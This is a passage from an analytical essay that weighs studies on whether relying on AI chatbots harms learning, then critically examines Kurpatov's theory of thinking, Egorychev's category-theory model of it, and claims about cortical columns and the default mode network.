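Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, praise the study by Kosmyna and colleagues for opening up the subject but raise many problems. They calculate that it needed about 159 participants. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 analyses on the EEG data without making clear how they corrected for so many, the same problem Bennett demonstrated with his dead salmon. They also contradicted themselves about which group quoted its essays better in the fourth session. Stanković and colleagues point out that lower connectivity could reflect lower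 motivation, a change of strategy or shifts in attention.

Their most interesting objection is that if relying on a tool creates cognitive debt, people who wrote with a search engine should have shown some too. Yet they quoted their own essays about as well as people who used no tools. So the trouble with quoting may have less to do with using a tool than with not having written the sentences, since we would expect people to remember their own sentences better.

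"Cognitive debt" has since become a loose term, so two people who both report it may have found quite different things. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that some software researchers use it for a team's fading shared understanding of its own program, which better documentation might fix.

Some of the better evidence that AI can harm learning comes from ordinary schoolwork. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI, summarises another 2026 analysis, which covered ten years and 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program that adjusts its exercises to each student. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the problems that AI could easily do for them. They later did worse on questions that tested what they remembered under supervision, when they could not use a chatbot to hide the loss.

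The study did not randomly assign access to ChatGPT, and schools changed in other ways over those ten years. Its results are also evidence about learning. Students who skip practice remember less, as they would if someone else did their homework, and this can happen without any change in their ability to think.

Studies in which students are given ChatGPT in their lessons have had more positive results. Žnidarič and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Wang and Fan, who found that students learnt more with it overall. The benefit tended to fade when students used it for longer than about eight weeks or let it do their thinking for them. In a meta-analysis of 17 studies, Qu and colleagues found large gains overall but weak or even negative effects on higher-order skills. The fading benefit is some reason to take Dubynin's warning seriously, though it isn't the loss of ability he predicted.

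*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 299 students of science and technology subjects, describes how a few weeks of skipped practice might turn into a permanent weakness. Students delegate a task to AI, get worse at doing it alone, and so need the AI more the next time. The survey found that older and more experienced students had not simply grown into responsible users, which makes this cycle more worrying if it exists. But the paper offers the cycle only as a possibility, and one survey can't show that it happens. Researchers would have to follow the same students for years and test them without AI each time. None of the 22 AI studies that Žnidarič and colleagues collected did anything like this. All of them tested people at a single time, and only two also had a part that lasted several weeks.

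Evidence partly supports the claim that reliance on AI weakens thinking. Students who let a chatbot do their work seem to learn less, so teachers have good reason to care how students use it. None of these studies shows that people lose reasoning skills they already had, and the broader prediction that a whole society will think less because of AI is untested.

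## Kurpatov's theory of thinking and the neuroscience behind it

Anyone who predicts that people will think less needs some account of what thinking is, and Kurpatov has one. He set it out in a 2018 book, *Методология мышления. Черновик* ("Methodology of thinking: a draft"). The philosopher Ilya Egorychev (2020), in *Категорная формализация «методологии мышления» А. В. Курпатова в контексте перспективных разработок AGI* ("A categorial formalization of Kurpatov's 'methodology of thought'"), translates it into category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes things through the relations between them. (He also posted an English version, *Categorial analysis of A. Kurpatov's "Methodology of thought"*, in October 2020.)

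Egorychev quotes from his private correspondence with Kurpatov, and the same St Petersburg publisher published a book by each of them in 2018. These ties make him a good guide to what Kurpatov means, but we shouldn't treat his approval as independent.

### Thinking as building

Kurpatov describes thinking as a process of building. In his account, the brain binds separate stimuli into a "thing" and relates that thing to what the mind already contains. He calls the result an intellectual object. Egorychev's examples include the wheel, scissors, long division, justice and the French language. On this view, someone trying to understand a problem is trying to build the object that would solve it.

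Kurpatov holds that no intellectual object is truly elementary, because even the simplest one combines several stimuli and has to mean something to the person who perceives it. He also rejects the idea that thinking has levels. In his view, the mind works on feelings, numbers and laws of physics in the same way, even though they seem very different to us.

In this theory, a person's existing picture of reality makes them ignore some new stimuli, notice others and reinterpret the rest. Kurpatov says that if he had no notion of saints, religion or great artists, a remark about St Jerome or Caravaggio would bounce off him like peas off a wall. The mild version of this claim is ordinary psychology, since people remember a text better when they know something about its subject. The strict version, that they don't perceive the unfamiliar information at all, is easy to refute, because many people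 can repeat a name they have just heard for the first time.

In a passage that Egorychev quotes, Kurpatov writes that an object of thought is nothing other than cortical columns and reflex arcs stuck together into neural complexes. A cortical column is a vertical group of neurons in the cerebral cortex that respond to similar inputs. A reflex arc is the nerve pathway behind an automatic reaction, such as the kick when a doctor taps your knee.

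### The mathematical model

Egorychev builds his model of an intellectual object from three parts. The first is a set of data, A. The second is a scale of values, Ω, which stands for the person having the experience and works like a ruler for measuring differences. The third is an expectation function, Exp, which takes any two items from A and returns a value on the scale. A high value means the two items fit together well in the situation as this person expects it to be.

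The function has to meet two conditions, for any items a, b and c:

- Exp(a, b) = Exp(b, a)
- Exp(a, b) ∧ Exp(b, c) ≤ Exp(a, c)

Under the first condition, order makes no difference. In the second, ∧ means "the smaller of the two" when the scale is an ordinary number line. So a must fit c at least as well as a fits b or b fits c, whichever fit is weaker.

Suppose someone walks into a kitchen expecting breakfast and sees a cup, a kettle and a hammer. With a scale from 0 to 1, the values (invented here) might look like this:

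| | Cup | Kettle | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Kettle | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Hammer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The diagonal shows how well each item fits itself, by which Egorychev means how close it comes to what the person expected to find in its place. He calls this the item's essence. The cup is close to what a hungry person expects, and the hammer isn't. The numbers for the same items would change if a carpenter came in looking for tools.

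Egorychev's own illustration comes from the philosopher Alain Badiou, who used the same mathematics to discuss Paul Dukas's opera *Ariadne and Bluebeard*. Bluebeard's five other wives are interchangeable, and they sing in chorus. Ariadne differs from them because she understands her position and refuses to accept it. Bluebeard falls in love with her and stops being the monster his name suggests, so his essence gets the lowest value on the scale. Egorychev adds that this is why Bluebeard sings nothing in the last act.

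Thinking then means making new objects from old ones. Egorychev represents the relations between objects as arrows and matches Kurpatov's stages of thought to standard operations on them. One operation, taking a limit, gathers all the information in a group of related objects into a single object. Another is exponentiation. Kurpatov writes that a perceived thing is "as it were" raised to the power of a person's knowledge, and Egorychev takes this literally. In ordinary mathematics, raising a set B to the power of a set A gives the set of all ways to assign a member of B to each member of A. If B has two members and A has three, there are 2³ = 8 ways.

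It's a neat translation, but Kurpatov's "as it were" suggests a metaphor, and Egorychev doesn't show that anything in a mind multiplies like this.

### Does the mathematics predict anything?

On a simple numerical scale, the second condition requires the two weakest links among any three items to be equal. If the cup and kettle score 0.8 and the kettle and hammer score 0.3, the cup and hammer must score exactly 0.3. A psychologist could test this by asking people how well things go together.

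The first condition is even easier to test, and some evidence may already count against it. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), Amos Tversky found that people judged North Korea more similar to China than China was to North Korea. If Exp describes judgments like these, the order matters and the model is wrong.

Egorychev could reply that Exp measures something other than judged similarity, or that reversing the question changes the person's inner state and so requires a different function. He likes his conditions to be weak because many functions then satisfy them, and a switch from one function to another can represent a change in the person. But if a change of state can explain any answer that contradicts the model, no answer can count against it. To make the model testable, he would have to specify in advance what Exp measures and how to measure the person's state.

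His most impressive conclusion is that the world of thought "really is" a topos, a kind of category with its own internal logic. Mathematicians have proved that the objects he chose for his model form a topos, but no theorem about those objects can establish whether thoughts behave like them.

Egorychev also says the translation came naturally, and takes this as a hint that category theory might supply a universal language for science. That may be true, but a language flexible enough to describe both a theory of thinking and an opera will also fit many other theories, including false ones, so the good fit is hardly evidence for Kurpatov's theory.

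Kurpatov's own theory has a similar problem. If every perception, feeling and idea is an intellectual object, it is hard to imagine a thought that would refute the theory. Egorychev mentions one possible measure, the number of "aha" moments someone needs before an idea forms. A researcher could, for example, count these moments as people learn long division and test whether the count predicts how well they later use it, but Egorychev reports no such study.

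### Cortical columns

Egorychev says that Kurpatov's physical account agrees very well with modern neurobiology. He credits the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle with discovering columns in the 1950s, and says the human cortex has about half a million of them, each with about 60,000 neurons, which makes 30 billion neurons. He divides the columns into 300 million modules of about 100 neurons, and says each module recognises one simple pattern.

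The arithmetic is right, but the total is too high. *Neocortical Neuron Number in Humans* (Bente Pakkenberg and Hans Jørgen Gundersen, 1997) estimated about 19 billion neurons in women's brains and 23 billion in men's. *Equal Numbers of Neuronal and Nonneuronal Cells Make the Human Brain an Isometrically Scaled-up Primate Brain* (Frederico Azevedo and colleagues, 2009) found about 16 billion. Egorychev's figures match those in *How to Create a Mind* (2012), a popular book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that Egorychev quotes at the start of the same section. For the 100-neuron modules, he refers to "more modern research" without naming a study, and his footnote on columns links to Wikipedia.

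This is careless, but the mistake is Egorychev's, and the sentence he quotes from Kurpatov contains no numbers. The theory doesn't depend on them either, and would work just as well with 16 billion neurons.

A more serious problem is that researchers disagree about whether the column is a working unit, one that does a job as a whole. Nobody seriously disputes that neurons stacked above one another often respond to similar things. But *The cortical column: a structure without a function* (2005), by Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams, argued that after half a century nobody had found what columns are for. One reason it gave is that some squirrel monkeys have clear columns for the left and right eye while others barely have any, with no known effect on their sight. Other researchers, including Jeff Hawkins, still build theories of intelligence on columns, so the question remains open.

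Kurpatov treats a disputed hypothesis as settled. Reflex arcs make his account harder to interpret, because the one behind the knee jerk runs through the spinal cord and doesn't need the cortex. A scientist trying to find the intellectual object "justice" in someone's brain wouldn't know where to look or how to recognize it.

### Can the theory do without the anatomy?

The best defence of Kurpatov is that this anatomy doesn't matter, because a model of thinking could be useful even if no column in the brain corresponds to a thought. Passengers can use a metro map to find where to change trains even though its distances are wrong.

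Egorychev says the brain is extremely good at making decisions when most of the information is missing, and that it evolved this ability by trading accuracy for speed. He regards the mind as a virtual machine, a program that happens to run on living tissue. He therefore argues that someone who wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do any intellectual task a human can, may do better to copy the abstract principles by which the brain processes information and reaches conclusions than to emulate the nervous system.

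This is a respectable position. A pocket calculator adds correctly without imitating the fingers of a child who is learning to count.

A September 2026 remark by Alexander Kugaevskikh, who runs a master's programme in AI systems at ITMO University in St Petersburg, supports part of it. He told RT that the neural networks behind AI's current successes have little in common with the brain, despite their name. He said some researchers do build systems that copy the biological brain, but these aren't widely used. He thought we might learn more about brains than about AI from a project to digitise a fly's brain and nervous system.

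Engineers can evidently get a long way without copying brain tissue. That doesn't show that they should copy the brain's principles instead, let alone that Kurpatov has identified those principles. The success of language models, which learn by predicting text, doesn't particularly support his theory either. Egorychev sees prediction as the main task of thinking, but many other theories also describe the brain as making predictions.

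A model can be useful without being literally accurate, as a metro map is. Egorychev suggests two procedures that might help programmers model rational thought, but offers no program or experiment. One procedure makes a set a member of itself, which he admits standard set theory forbids.

Kurpatov's own view of methodology also makes this defence harder to use. According to Egorychev, Kurpatov holds that a working methodology must start from something that exists in reality, and that nobody can build one around "God", "ethics" or "history" because we can't say what these really are. Intellectual objects are supposed to pass this test because they can, at least in principle, be reduced to groups of neurons. If the theory doesn't need the neurons, intellectual objects lose this supposed advantage over concepts like ethics.

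### The default mode network

Kurpatov's public warnings draw little on this mathematics. People associate them with simpler brain science about the resting brain's default mode network, which Egorychev's paper doesn't mention. A limited search found no passage in which Kurpatov himself says that consuming information switches this network off, so the claim can be tested but not attributed to him. The Nizhnevartovsk school leaflet contains a similar claim.

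Kruglov and Kruglov (2020), in *Adaptive Changes in the Psyche of Homo sapiens*, give a more academic version. They argue that when images follow one another too quickly, each replaces the last before the viewer can process it. In their account, the viewer then misses the final step of perception, which they assign to the default mode network, and finds it harder to concentrate and filter information. Their paper is an opinion piece with no original measurements. It is also less pessimistic than the leaflet. They regard "clip thinking" as an adaptation that lets people take in more short pieces of information, and consider it too early to say which kind of thinking works better.

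The claim starts from a real finding. Galinato (2022) explains in *Rest* that the network is more active when people relax and avoid complicated tasks, and quietens when they start doing or thinking about something. But a student working through a difficult proof would also quieten the network while still thinking, so the same effect during scrolling doesn't show that thinking has stopped.

Not everything the network does is worth protecting, either. Psychiatric Times' *Mindwandering* (2022) links it to planning and daydreaming, but also to worrying and ruminating. Vinod Menon, who helped to define the network in 2003, argues in Stanford's *Why do our minds wander?* that daydreaming may be central to our creativity, our sense of self and many psychiatric disorders. An evening without a phone might therefore lead to worry as well as good ideas.

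"Switches off" is also wrong, because the network's activity tends to fall gradually as a task gets harder, and some kinds of information engage it. In *Dynamic Reconfiguration of the Default Mode Network during Narrative Comprehension* (2016), Erez Simony and colleagues scanned people as they listened to a story. Regions of the network responded in a coordinated way across listeners when the story made sense, and much less so when the researchers scrambled it. Following a story is a way of consuming information, so consuming information does not always switch the network off.

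A narrower claim about short, disconnected clips might still be true. Researchers could test it by scanning the same people while they scroll, read a novel and rest, and giving them problems to solve after each activity. The claim would have some support if scrolling reduced the network's activity most and people solved fewer problems afterwards. That wouldn't show lasting harm, because the network can become active again when the video ends.
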